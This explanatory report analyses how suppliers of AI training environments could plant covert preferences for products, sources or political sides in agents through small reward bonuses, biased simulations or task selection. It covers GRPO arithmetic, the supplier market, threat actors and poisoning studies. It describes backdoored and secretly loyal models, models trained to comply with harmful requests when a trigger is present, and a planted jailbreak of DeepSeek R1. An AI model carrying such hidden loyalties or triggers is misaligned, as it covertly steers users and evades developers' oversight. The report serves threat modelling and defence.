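# Steering AI agents toward particular products, services or parties through training rewards

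## Who builds training environments for AI agents, and who might want to tilt them

AI agents are language models that use software to pursue a goal, for example by running code, searching the web, clicking through a site or calling another company's service. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google teach agents to do this largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model tries a task many times, a test or a judging model scores each try, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model practises in training environments, which are simulated workspaces such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping site or a set of office tools. Outside companies, here called environment suppliers, build many of these environments and sell them to the developers, often with the scoring included.

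The seller therefore influences what the agent learns. Much of an agent's work involves choices its user never specified, such as which payment service to install or which newspaper to cite. Whoever writes the scoring could give slightly more credit to attempts that choose a particular company, source or political side. The agent might then carry that preference into everyday use without its developer or users knowing. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows an environment supplier doing this, and the concern is based on how the training works and who sells the environments.

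### How a scored attempt changes a model

Suppose a developer wants its agent to get better at web programming. One task is to add a database to a small restaurant-booking application that loses every booking when it restarts. Several companies sell suitable hosted databases, including two we'll call Alder and Birch, which the prompt doesn't mention.

Barber and Denain, who described the trade for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, split such an exercise into a task and an environment. The task consists of the prompt and a grader, which decides whether, or how far, the agent met the goal. The environment is everything the agent can do and everything that responds to it. Here that means the application's files, a command line, and simulated versions of the Alder and Birch services. One complete try is called an attempt ("rollout" in technical papers), and its score is the reward. For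 the booking application, the grader might be a short program that saves a booking, restarts the application and checks whether the booking is still there, giving a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if not.

The training procedure then compares attempts. In GRPO, one common algorithm, the model tries the same task several times, and each attempt affects the update according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. (GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards.) The update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from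 them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, so the update strengthens or weakens every step, including the choice between the Alder and Birch databases, even though the grader ignores the brand. If the three passing attempts all happened to use Alder, the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose Alder next time. These chance effects should roughly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent difference does not, whether it comes from a small bonus that somebody wrote into the grader or from a simulated Birch that crashes more often than the real one.

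Automated tests leave little room for taste, but a lot of work has no clean test. Such work is often graded with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model applies to the attempt. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests while some embody better engineering trade-offs. Grading those trade-offs takes an opinion. A rubric line such as "uses a well-supported managed database" would look like sound practice to most reviewers, but it could also quietly reward agents for choosing Alder.

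A tilted grader could also affect models developed after the one it first trained. Developers train later models to imitate successful attempts by earlier ones. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that buyers of website copies reuse them for future models and use records of old attempts in other stages of training.

### The trade in environments

Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment startups and model developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. Specialised startups build many of the environments. Firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments as well. Developers also build some in-house, to avoid paying the supplier's margin and to keep their training priorities secret. Product companies have the most obvious interest in how the agents turn out. Barber and Denain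 call them natural partners for environments around their own software, since a company like Salesforce or Slack knows its own product's quirks best. They point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. The exact terms are unknown, but they think the product companies probably often help at least to create the environments or tasks.

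In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialised suppliers of training environments, almost all of them young firms with fewer than 20 staff and at most three customers. They believe Anthropic was working with more than a dozen; OpenAI bought from fewer but spent more.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and at $20,000 for rare, especially complex software tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, a copy of a website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack could cost around $300,000. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, so training may repeat a single supplier's assumptions about how Slack behaves, or when an agent should use it, many times.

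The price range has since widened. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk from 2026, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody said that tasks ran from $50 to $10,000, mentioned $2,000 as a price for legal work, and added that certain leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that many tasks would bring in $100 million a month from one buyer, about what Mercor took in from all its customers in an average month of early 2026. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays a report in The Information that put Mercor's revenue for the half-year at $614 million, some 91% of it from model developers. Presumably few developers buy 50,000 tasks a month, or most tasks cost far less than $2,000. The business is clearly growing. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, twice the figure of a year before,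 and Scale AI, another large data company, states that nearly half of its new data projects involve environments.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive sale to one developer as for shared sale. Foody says Mercor does both. Its closed-off teams make custom sets for single customers, and it sells ready-made sets, in which it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars, to several. Younger developers mostly buy the ready-made sets. A tilt in a shared set would reach several companies' models at once, and it could also cross borders. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, some of which also supply environments.

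Buyers inspect what they buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently gave top priority to preventing reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. Mercor's reviewers go through sample attempts, ten at a time, to check that the scores fit the goal. In China, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), large developers test whether each supplier's data measurably improve the model and permanently blacklist suppliers whose data fail. These checks establish that a high reward means a solved task and that the material improves the model. A grader that gave a slightly higher reward to a working booking application on Alder than to the same application on Birch would probably pass all of them, because the application on Alder does solve the task.

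### Motive and access

A product company has an obvious motive. If coding agents install Alder by default, Alder gains customers who never compared it with anything else. The company could influence training indirectly by building the training copy of its own service, paying a supplier, or owning part of one. Some product companies already openly hold stakes in suppliers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) lists Salesforce, Zoom and Nvidia among the investors in Mercor's November round. Mercor had bought Deeptune in July, and *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) describes Deeptune's simulations as training agents to use Excel, Salesforce and Slack. Salesforce therefore owns part of a company that trains agents to use Salesforce. People close to the AI developers hold such stakes too. *Plato raises $16M to build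 fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as a backer of one environment startup, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders backed another. Nothing suggests that any of these investors has influenced a grader.

Developers react to who owns a supplier. Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta took over much of Scale AI, several rival developers mostly stopped hiring Scale. The rivals were worried about Meta learning which data they valued most, not about tampering.

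The supplier has the best access of any outsider, because it writes the prompt, the environment and the grader. It would have a motive to tilt the training only if someone else paid it, and it has strong reasons to refuse. A firm with three customers would not survive if one of them found that a grader gave extra reward because a third party had paid for it. The supplier would also struggle to promise the payer a result, because suppliers often cannot tell whether a developer uses an environment for reinforcement learning, worked examples or testing.

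Suppliers hire lawyers, doctors and programmers as contractors to design tasks, write the expected solutions and, in many cases, specify what earns a reward. A contractor who favours a product, or has taken a side payment to promote it, could write that preference into a rubric, though only for the tasks that person works on. Subcontracting makes such a person hard to trace, because a buyer at the top of the chain can hardly know who wrote a given line. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until each item paid 1.5 to 3 yuan, with careful work in the first 5% and padding in the rest.

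Outsiders might also tilt environments by breaking into a supplier's systems. In March 2026, hackers exploited a weakness in LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software, and took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines. The breach shows that outsiders can get in, though Lazarus describes only theft, not changes to tasks or graders. Foody told her that every leading developer had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. This conflicts with Wired's reporting, cited by 茄子, that Meta suspended its work with Mercor afterward and had not resumed it as of late July.

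Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states the most likely to tamper with a model's training. States have the money and skill to break into networks, recruit employees or compromise a company further up the supply chain. They may not need to touch the training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats the environment as a separate entry point, where a doctored web page or tool output leads an agent to produce contaminated examples that are then used in later training. A political group has fewer means. It might rely on a sympathetic contractor or contribute to an open collection of environments, such as the one run by the startup Prime Intellect. Its natural target would be a research task whose rubric rewards "reliable" sources.

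The AI developer doesn't need these indirect routes, because it controls all of training. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists company leaders alongside states as the actors of most concern, because senior executives have direct access to the training systems and can bypass monitoring. Developers can also have a more ordinary commercial interest. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, and Kourabi and Patel expect it to eventually train its Gemini models on how people use them. That would be a sensible way to make Gemini good at spreadsheets. But when a Gemini agent has to choose a spreadsheet program, Gemini is an affiliated model, meaning that its developer owns one of the options.

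The strength of the commercial motive is debatable. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats, arguing that tampering takes great skill and pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. They consider a trader who biases models towards certain shares and find the scheme too uncertain and too exposed to regulators. Their argument seems right for criminals but is weaker for a database company, which would profit through ordinary sales. They also assume that tampering with the later stages of training generally requires an insider, because the data is private, but outside environment suppliers make some of that data.

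The closest case they report involved no supplier and favoured no product. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, the text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. Most suppliers don't let outsiders inspect their environments, so the lack of a known commercial case is only weak evidence that none exists.

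### When a preference counts as a covert loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. One of their examples is xAI's Grok 4, a deployed model that looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Read literally, this definition would include loyalties that arose by accident. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, includes the condition that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Here, "covert loyalty" means a preference that someone planted on purpose and kept from the people affected.

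The booking application shows why intent and disclosure both matter. Suppose Alder and the developer announce a partnership, Alder supplies a realistic copy of its service for training, and the agent's documentation states that the agent will suggest Alder first. Users may dislike this, but they can read about it and use a different agent. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with disclosed loyalties like this.

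Now suppose that nobody wants to favour anyone, but the copy of Alder works well and the copy of Birch is full of bugs. Attempts that use Birch fail more often, so the agent learns to avoid it. The bad simulation benefits Alder just as a bribe would, though no loyalty is involved. Buggy copies are common; one researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the number of hastily coded, useless website clones on the market.

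If Alder instead pays the supplier to put a bonus in the grader, and neither tells the developer, the result is a covert loyalty. A publicly announced partnership also produces a covert loyalty if it includes an undisclosed bonus, because the public knows about the deal but not the preference. The terms of existing partnerships are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them include such a bonus.

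Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth runs from loyalties with a narrow trigger, such as a password known only to the attacker, to those that lead a model to check every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth runs from one fixed act to whatever the model judges most useful. A preference for Alder is low on action breadth, since all the agent does is pick Alder. It is somewhere in the middle on activation breadth, because it needs no password but has no effect until a job calls for a database. The worst cases in this literature are far from that position. As a reply in the discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out, subtly favouring an entity is quite different from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf.

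A modest loyalty of this kind may be easier to plant, and in one respect it should be easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne regard a constant bias as the least worrying form of tampering, because an evaluator can expose it by asking about the same subject repeatedly. But they have political bias in mind, where evaluators know which subjects to raise. To detect a bias toward Alder, an evaluator must first think to test the agent's choice of database, then show that it picks Alder more often than Alder's popularity alone would explain.

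Two of the reassurances in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* are also weaker when the principal is a company with something to sell. The first is the essay's argument that auditors can test for likely principals by name, since only about 25 officials and executives deserve high priority. Thousands of companies sell products that an agent might choose. The second is its argument that different developers' models will not share a loyalty, because a single principal is unlikely to penetrate every developer, so one company's model can check another's. A principal working through an environment supplier would not have to penetrate any developer, only to use a popular set of environments that the supplier sells to several developers, at a fifth or a quarter of the exclusive price.

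## What a small reward for one supplier does to an agent's choices

How much a principal would gain from tilted training environments depends on where the tilt enters training and how the training algorithm handles small differences in reward. A bonus of 0.02 on top of a reward of 1 can have almost no effect, or as much effect as the difference between solving a task and failing it, depending mostly on how the other attempts at the same task turned out.

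### Four places where a preference can enter

An agent could learn to prefer Alder, the database company in the restaurant-booking example, because of how its work is scored, how the simulated world works, which tasks are chosen, or a bias in the model that judges it.

The score is the most direct route. The grader gives 1 for a working booking application, and 1.02 if the application runs on Alder.

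Training can favour Alder even without a bonus if the simulated copy of Birch, its competitor, is buggy. If attempts on Birch fail five percentage points more often, they earn 0.05 less on average, which outweighs the bonus. Such differences arise easily. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (Alibaba's MAI Team, 2026) describes training a phone assistant partly in scripted sandboxes, which offer only the tools that somebody has implemented, and partly in environments where a language model makes up the responses, which may contradict earlier ones. An agent trained this way would presumably come to favour the apps that were simulated better.

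The choice of tasks is harder to fault, because each task can be fair on its own. If every job that needs a database comes with an existing Alder account, or requires a feature that only Alder has, Alder is the right answer every time. The agent may then learn to choose Alder whenever it needs a database. Alibaba's team draws its first tasks from product requirements, lists of available tools and typical user scenarios, so a product missing from those lists can never be the right answer. The team does guard against a narrower version of the problem by specifying a goal and a test for completion in each task and letting the agent choose how to get there.

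A judging model may favor a supplier without anyone intending it, because it learned from the web to give familiar names higher scores. This bias matters in borderline cases if the judge only passes or fails each attempt, but it can matter every time if the judge scores on a fine scale. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that with continuous scores, the standard training formula can magnify very small differences between responses into large ones.

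### What GRPO does with a bonus

That formula belongs to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with 64 attempts per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common in later work. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in a group are, so dividing by it puts all groups on a similar scale, whether their rewards differ by a lot or a little. The further an attempt's advantage is from zero, the more strongly training pushes the agent towards or away from the steps in that attempt.

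Suppose all eight attempts at the booking application succeed, and the three on Alder earn the extra 0.02. The mean reward is 1.0075, so the Alder attempts are 0.0125 above it and the other five are 0.0075 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.0097, gives the Alder attempts an advantage of about +1.29 and the others about −0.77.

If there had been no bonus, and the three Alder attempts had succeeded while the other five failed, the advantages would have been the same. The update therefore treats a working application on Birch as it would treat a broken one. The size of the bonus doesn't affect the advantages, because a bonus ten times smaller would shrink the differences in reward and the standard deviation by the same factor. Without any bonus, all eight attempts would have earned the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

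The result changes when some attempts fail. Suppose four of the eight fail and earn 0, and two of the four successes use Alder. The mean is now 0.505, and the standard deviation is also about 0.505 because most of the spread comes from the gap between success and failure. The successes on Alder get about +1.02, the other successes about +0.98, and the failures −1.00. The bonus now separates two working applications by only 0.04, compared with 2.07 in the first group.

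These results follow from the formula, so they hold wherever a developer uses it. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, show that in general the weight of a small extra reward approximately cancels when all attempts otherwise tie, but generally does not when their other rewards differ. (They use a slightly different standard deviation, which would turn the first pair of numbers into +1.21 and −0.72.) The cancellation weakens for very small bonuses because training programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter add 0.000001, while *TIER* (2026), which trains models to combine tools, adds 0.0001. With *TIER*'s setting, a bonus of 0.0001 would give the Alder attempts about +0.42.

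Several teams have seen the arithmetic affect training in practice, with small rewards that had nothing to do with suppliers. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based world and added a small reward for correctly predicting what they would see next. In groups where every attempt failed, this extra reward was often the main remaining difference between attempts. The largest advantages in those groups stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend, whether Wang weighted the extra reward at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less, because the agents had learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents with the same extra reward succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training.

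A supplier bonus would not normally ruin an agent's performance like this, since choosing Alder doesn't stop it from finishing the job. But the finding that cutting the weight to a tenth made no visible difference still applies. Wang's failed groups also suggest a risk if the grader gives the bonus for using Alder even when the application doesn't work. Eight failures, three of them on Alder, would then produce the same +1.29 and −0.77 as eight successes with the same split, so an agent could learn to prefer Alder on tasks it cannot yet do.

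Alibaba's phone assistant shows the same effect among successful attempts. The team subtracted a small penalty for long reasoning and heavy tool use once most attempts at a task succeeded. They found that the division would magnify this penalty to full size when every attempt succeeded, so they set a minimum value for the divisor. Without that minimum, the agent's outputs became even shorter, but its accuracy in training stayed well below that of the version with it.

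*GDPO* (2026) reports a test in which a model learned a secondary reward only when the division was used. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With the division, 76% of outputs had the right format. Without it none did, although the accuracy of the calls was nearly the same (30.2% with the division and 29.3% without). The paper attributes the failure to unstable training. Its own method normalises each reward separately before adding them up. If a supplier bonus were a separate reward, this method would raise it to full size even in groups where half the attempts fail, but it could not do so if the bonus were already part of a single score.

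A large bonus, unlike a small one, also matters in groups with many failures. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a training run where a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer. By the paper's algebra, the longer correct answers get a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the group is correct. As the tasks became easier for the model, training began to suppress correct but long answers. With a 0.02 bonus and three-eighths of the successes on Alder, the same algebra gives a threshold above 99%, so in a group of eight, a working application on Birch gets a negative advantage only if all eight attempts succeed.

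These advantages do not translate directly into changes in behaviour. Gwak and Ritter warn that the size of an update also depends on the model's gradients, limits on how far one update may go, and any penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that updates are noisier when they come from groups with little spread in rewards. A consistent bonus would still have an effect despite the noise if training included enough such groups, but the number needed depends on the training run.

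### How far the preference can move

Some developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and a coefficient, β (beta), sets how much each unit of movement costs. If training maximises average reward minus β times this divergence, and runs until nothing more can be gained, the result has a simple form:

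new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the agent initially chooses Alder 30% of the time, the alternatives work equally well, and choosing Alder earns a bonus of 0.02. At β = 0.01, the bonus multiplies Alder's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its share rises to about 76%. At β = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.22 and the share rises to 34%.

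The size of the bonus matters here, unlike in the tied GRPO group, because the formula uses the reward without rescaling it. If a developer divides by the standard deviation first, the values weighed against the penalty become about a hundred times larger in the example with eight successes, so the same β limits the model's change far less. The coefficients in published GRPO recipes therefore can't be used directly in the formula.

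Those recipes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* and *TIER* use a penalty coefficient of 0.04, which would put Alder at 41% if the reward were not divided by the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter use 0.001. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open recipe for training agents, divides by the standard deviation and has no such penalty. Without the penalty, a steady advantage would move Alder's share towards 100% for as long as training continued. Leading developers rarely publish their settings, so any figure for a commercial agent is an assumption.

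The starting point for the penalty may also move. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that trains in rounds and measures each round's penalty from the model the previous round produced, so the shifts compound. Ten rounds at β = 0.1, each run to its end point, multiply Alder's odds as much as one round at β = 0.01, and Alder again ends up at 76%. Something similar could happen across generations of models if a developer starts each new model from the last one and reuses the environments.

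The formula also shows why it is easier to shift a choice between options the model already tries than to teach it something new. It multiplies the old probability, so an option that starts at zero stays there. The bonus that takes Alder from 30% to 76% would raise an option with a 0.01% share to only 0.07%. GRPO has the same limitation in practice because it can only reward options that appear in the sample. If all attempts succeed and each has a 30% chance of using Alder, about 94% of groups of eight contain both Alder and something else, so the bonus makes rewards differ within those groups. If the chance is 1%, fewer than 8% of groups contain both.

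When a rare choice does turn up, it gets a bigger push. A single Alder attempt among eight successes has an advantage of about +2.65. But most training methods limit how much one update can change a choice's probability. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that with a common setting, one update can raise an action's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%. A 30% choice could rise to 36%. Going from 1% to 30% would take at least 19 updates, even if each were the maximum size.

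Training an agent to prefer Alder is therefore much easier than training it to copy customer records to an outside server, which a normal agent would hardly ever do by chance. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives some support from mathematics. Training on much easier questions nearly doubled one model's accuracy on hard ones, and the paper's explanation is that the training reinforced reasoning the model already had. Database companies with reasonable products are already among the choices an agent might make. A company absent from the agent's training data would first have to appear in the tool list or the documentation.

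### What strengthens or weakens a bonus

A bonus is strongest when attempts tie, so its effect depends heavily on the pass rate. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in about two thirds of groups. At a 70% pass rate, where one of Barber and Denain's interviewees might discard a task, all eight succeed in about 6% of groups. Larger groups tie less often. With 64 attempts and a 95% pass rate, only about one group in 27 is perfect. These figures are calculated on the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. *DAPO* reports that in an actual training run, the share of tasks its model always solved kept rising, which would give a bonus more influence over time unless somebody removed those tasks.

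*DAPO* drops every group in which all attempts are correct or all are wrong. It judges this by correctness, so a bonus would not keep such a group in training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes a version of another common filter, which discards a group only if all its rewards are identical. This filter would keep a group of eight successes in which three earned a bonus, even though the bonus is the only reason their rewards differ. The two filters have the same purpose, and a developer might not notice the difference as long as its graders gave only 0 or 1, because both filters would then drop the same groups.

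The other obvious change is to leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes this as Dr. GRPO, on the grounds that dividing gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) omits the division for graded answers, because it would give rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 about the same effect as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that omitting it improved the quality and variety of answers when scores were fine-grained and noisy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sorts the methods by what they do with the standard deviation, a difference that matters in practice when there is a bonus. The table applies each method to the two groups from the example. Its last row assumes that Alibaba's floor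 takes effect at a 90% success rate, which makes the smallest allowed divisor 0.3.

| Method | All eight succeed: Alder / others | Four fail: success on Alder / other success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 / −0.77 | +1.02 / +0.98 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | +0.0125 / −0.0075 | +0.515 / +0.495 |
| *DAPO* (drops ties in correctness) | group dropped | +1.02 / +0.98 |
| *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (floor of 0.3) | +0.04 / −0.03 | +1.02 / +0.98 |

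The methods in the table reduce the bonus to roughly its nominal size, but none removes it, and a small, steady difference can still add up over a long training run. *Think Twice* uses another fix, raising any negative advantage of a correct attempt to zero. That would stop training from penalizing working applications on Birch, but training would still reinforce those on Alder. Birch's share would therefore still fall, since the shares have to add up to 100%.

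Mixing in environments from other suppliers can dilute a bonus, but not reliably. If one in ten database tasks carries the 0.02 bonus and the model can't tell which, the average bonus is 0.002, and at β = 0.01 the formula gives Alder 34% instead of 76%. Under GRPO, however, eight successes on a task without the bonus all get the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to training and can't correct an earlier reward for Alder. Only a penalty for drifting, or tasks on which another database does better, would pull the model back. Tasks that never call for a database would not help much either. In a related setting, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Backdoors in RLVR*) planted a behaviour that stayed about as strong when they mixed thousands of clean tasks into the training.

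Mixing may also work indirectly. If the tilted tasks all look alike, for instance because they come from one supplier's distinctive workspace, the model could learn to prefer Alder only there and choose normally everywhere else, which would be of little use to the principal. The arithmetic cannot show how far a preference learned in one simulated office carries over to real ones.

Rewarding real quality is the most natural protection, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo it. Suppose applications on Birch work 95% of the time and those on Alder 90%, with the 0.02 bonus for Alder paid only on success. An attempt then earns 0.95 on average on Birch and 0.918 on Alder, so training without the division moves the agent towards Birch, the better product. Under GRPO with four attempts of each kind per group, all eight attempts succeed in about 53% of groups, and in those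 every Alder attempt gets +1 and every Birch attempt −1. Averaged over all groups, the bonus favours Alder by slightly more than 1, and Birch's better reliability offsets only about 0.14 of that. The agent learns to prefer the worse product because small differences in reliability rarely show up in a group of eight, while the bonus takes effect whenever all eight attempts succeed.

Grading real quality more finely would help. If the grader also measured speed, cost or maintainability, working applications would no longer tie. If these real differences gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the bonus would separate Alder from the rest by only about 0.2, a tenth of its effect among exact ties. But this works only if the extra criteria are neutral between suppliers, and each new criterion gives the preferences of the judging model or a contractor another way to affect the scores.

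## Training experiments that planted a preference on purpose

The arithmetic shows which way a bonus pushes an agent, but only training runs can show how far the agent moves and whether the preference carries over to other kinds of work. Researchers have deliberately tampered with training in many such runs, mostly to study security. They have made models bring up Coca-Cola or Donald Trump, taught agents to leak customer data, and openly trained models to sell. Nobody appears to have published a run that gave an agent a bonus for picking a particular supplier, so these related results are the best evidence available.

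### Changing which answer counts as better

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which learns to grade answers from them, or to train the language model directly through direct preference optimization (DPO). Whoever supplies the pairs has some influence over which answers later count as good.

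In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could only add preference pairs to a public data set. They chose six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell and Planned Parenthood, and had a language model rewrite good answers to mention a target favourably or, in separate runs, unfavourably. Most of the added pairs marked the rewritten answer as the better one. The additions came to 1% of one data set and 4.6% of another. On the second, a reward model trained without the added pairs preferred the rewritten answer to the original 22% of the time, while the poisoned model did so 88% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

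They then used the poisoned reward model to train a language model, FLAN-T5 XXL. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 answers and was trained on the one with the highest score. In most of the experiments, one round of this training doubled the frequency of the planted mentions, and further rounds usually raised it more. This is good evidence that a reward model that favors one brand passes that preference on to the model it trains. But the rewritten answers had also been used in the language model's earlier fine-tuning, so it could learn the mentions from those examples as well as from the reward. Keeping the data for the two stages separate weakened the attack, so a supplier who controlled only the score would probably achieve less.

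In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 22 open models but added a trigger, a cue in the prompt that switches the planted behaviour on. They altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ended with a certain stock question. The attacker again needed access to only part of the data, plus a commercial model to do the rewriting. With the trigger present, Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned Tesla 65 percentage points more often than a cleanly trained copy, and Starbucks 98 points more often. Yi-1.5-9B hardly changed how often it mentioned any of the four targets. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the targets about as often as cleanly trained ones.

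Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase across the four targets was 8 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 78 for the 14-billion one and 54 for the 32-billion one. In Llama-2, it dropped from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. The effect on answer quality also varied. On prompts with the trigger, Qwen-1.5-14B's answers were judged more helpful than the data set's own good answers 58% of the time after clean training, but only 26–51% of the time after poisoning. Phi-2, which barely learned the planted mentions, became no less helpful.

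Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the share of altered data. They conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data matters, but their fit suggests that very small shares have little effect. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, it gives a mention rate of about 0.25% when 1% of the data is altered, 4.5% at 3% and nearly 80% at 5%. The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the share. When they replaced the stock question with an out-of-place phrase about saving energy, the increase for the same model at a 3% share rose from 6 points to 94. Models seem to link a behaviour to a distinctive cue very readily, which strengthens the suspicion that an agent might learn to prefer Alder only inside the supplier's recognisable workspace.

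A model can also learn to rank an answer first without reliably writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The models still improved on the ordinary benchmark. They learned the planted preference, giving the negative answers higher probability, but on new prompts they wrote such answers less often than this would suggest.

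A theoretical result helps explain what an attacker needs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied attackers who can only flip existing labels. They proved that in a simplified form of DPO each flip pushes training by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in, and that

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ ÷ 2β

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, and β is a training setting. The stronger that pull, the more labels the attacker has to flip. Flipping more labels may still not be enough, because their combined effect has to push the model toward the behaviour the attacker wants. Somebody who wanted to promote Alder by flipping labels would fail with a data set that contains nothing about databases. An environment supplier doesn't have this problem, since it writes the tasks.

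### Changing the tasks and leaving the grader alone

Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who supplies training tasks but cannot change the grader or the model. They used verifiable rewards, where a fixed program checks the final answer. They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science or programming. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request would usually stop before solving the problem and miss the reward. The grader checked only the answer to the ordinary problem.

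That was enough for GRPO to reinforce compliance. After training with the maths problems, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters complied with 64–76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, up from 9–25% for the original models. Their maths scores stayed within 1.5 points of those of cleanly trained models, and without the trigger the five models were about as safe as the cleanly trained ones.

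The attackers needed some skill. They tried candidate tasks on other open models and kept those whose results varied most between attempts. Without this selection, success on one test fell from 59% to 43%. A drop is expected because the algorithm learns only from groups of attempts with unequal rewards.

Guo and colleagues also planted the behaviour by imitation training, using 200 worked examples on a 3-billion-parameter model. Imitation worked slightly better on familiar kinds of harm. On unfamiliar ones, including tasks for agents, the model trained by reinforcement learning complied 82% of the time and the model trained by imitation 39%. If brand preferences behave the same way, a preference learned through rewards would carry over to new situations more than one learned from examples. It is very uncertain that they do, because the experiment brought back a general willingness to comply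 that safety training had suppressed, and the team says its method is for now limited to getting past safety rules. The experiment does support one of the routes from the previous section, in which training with an impartial grader produces a preference because the tasks let only one choice succeed.

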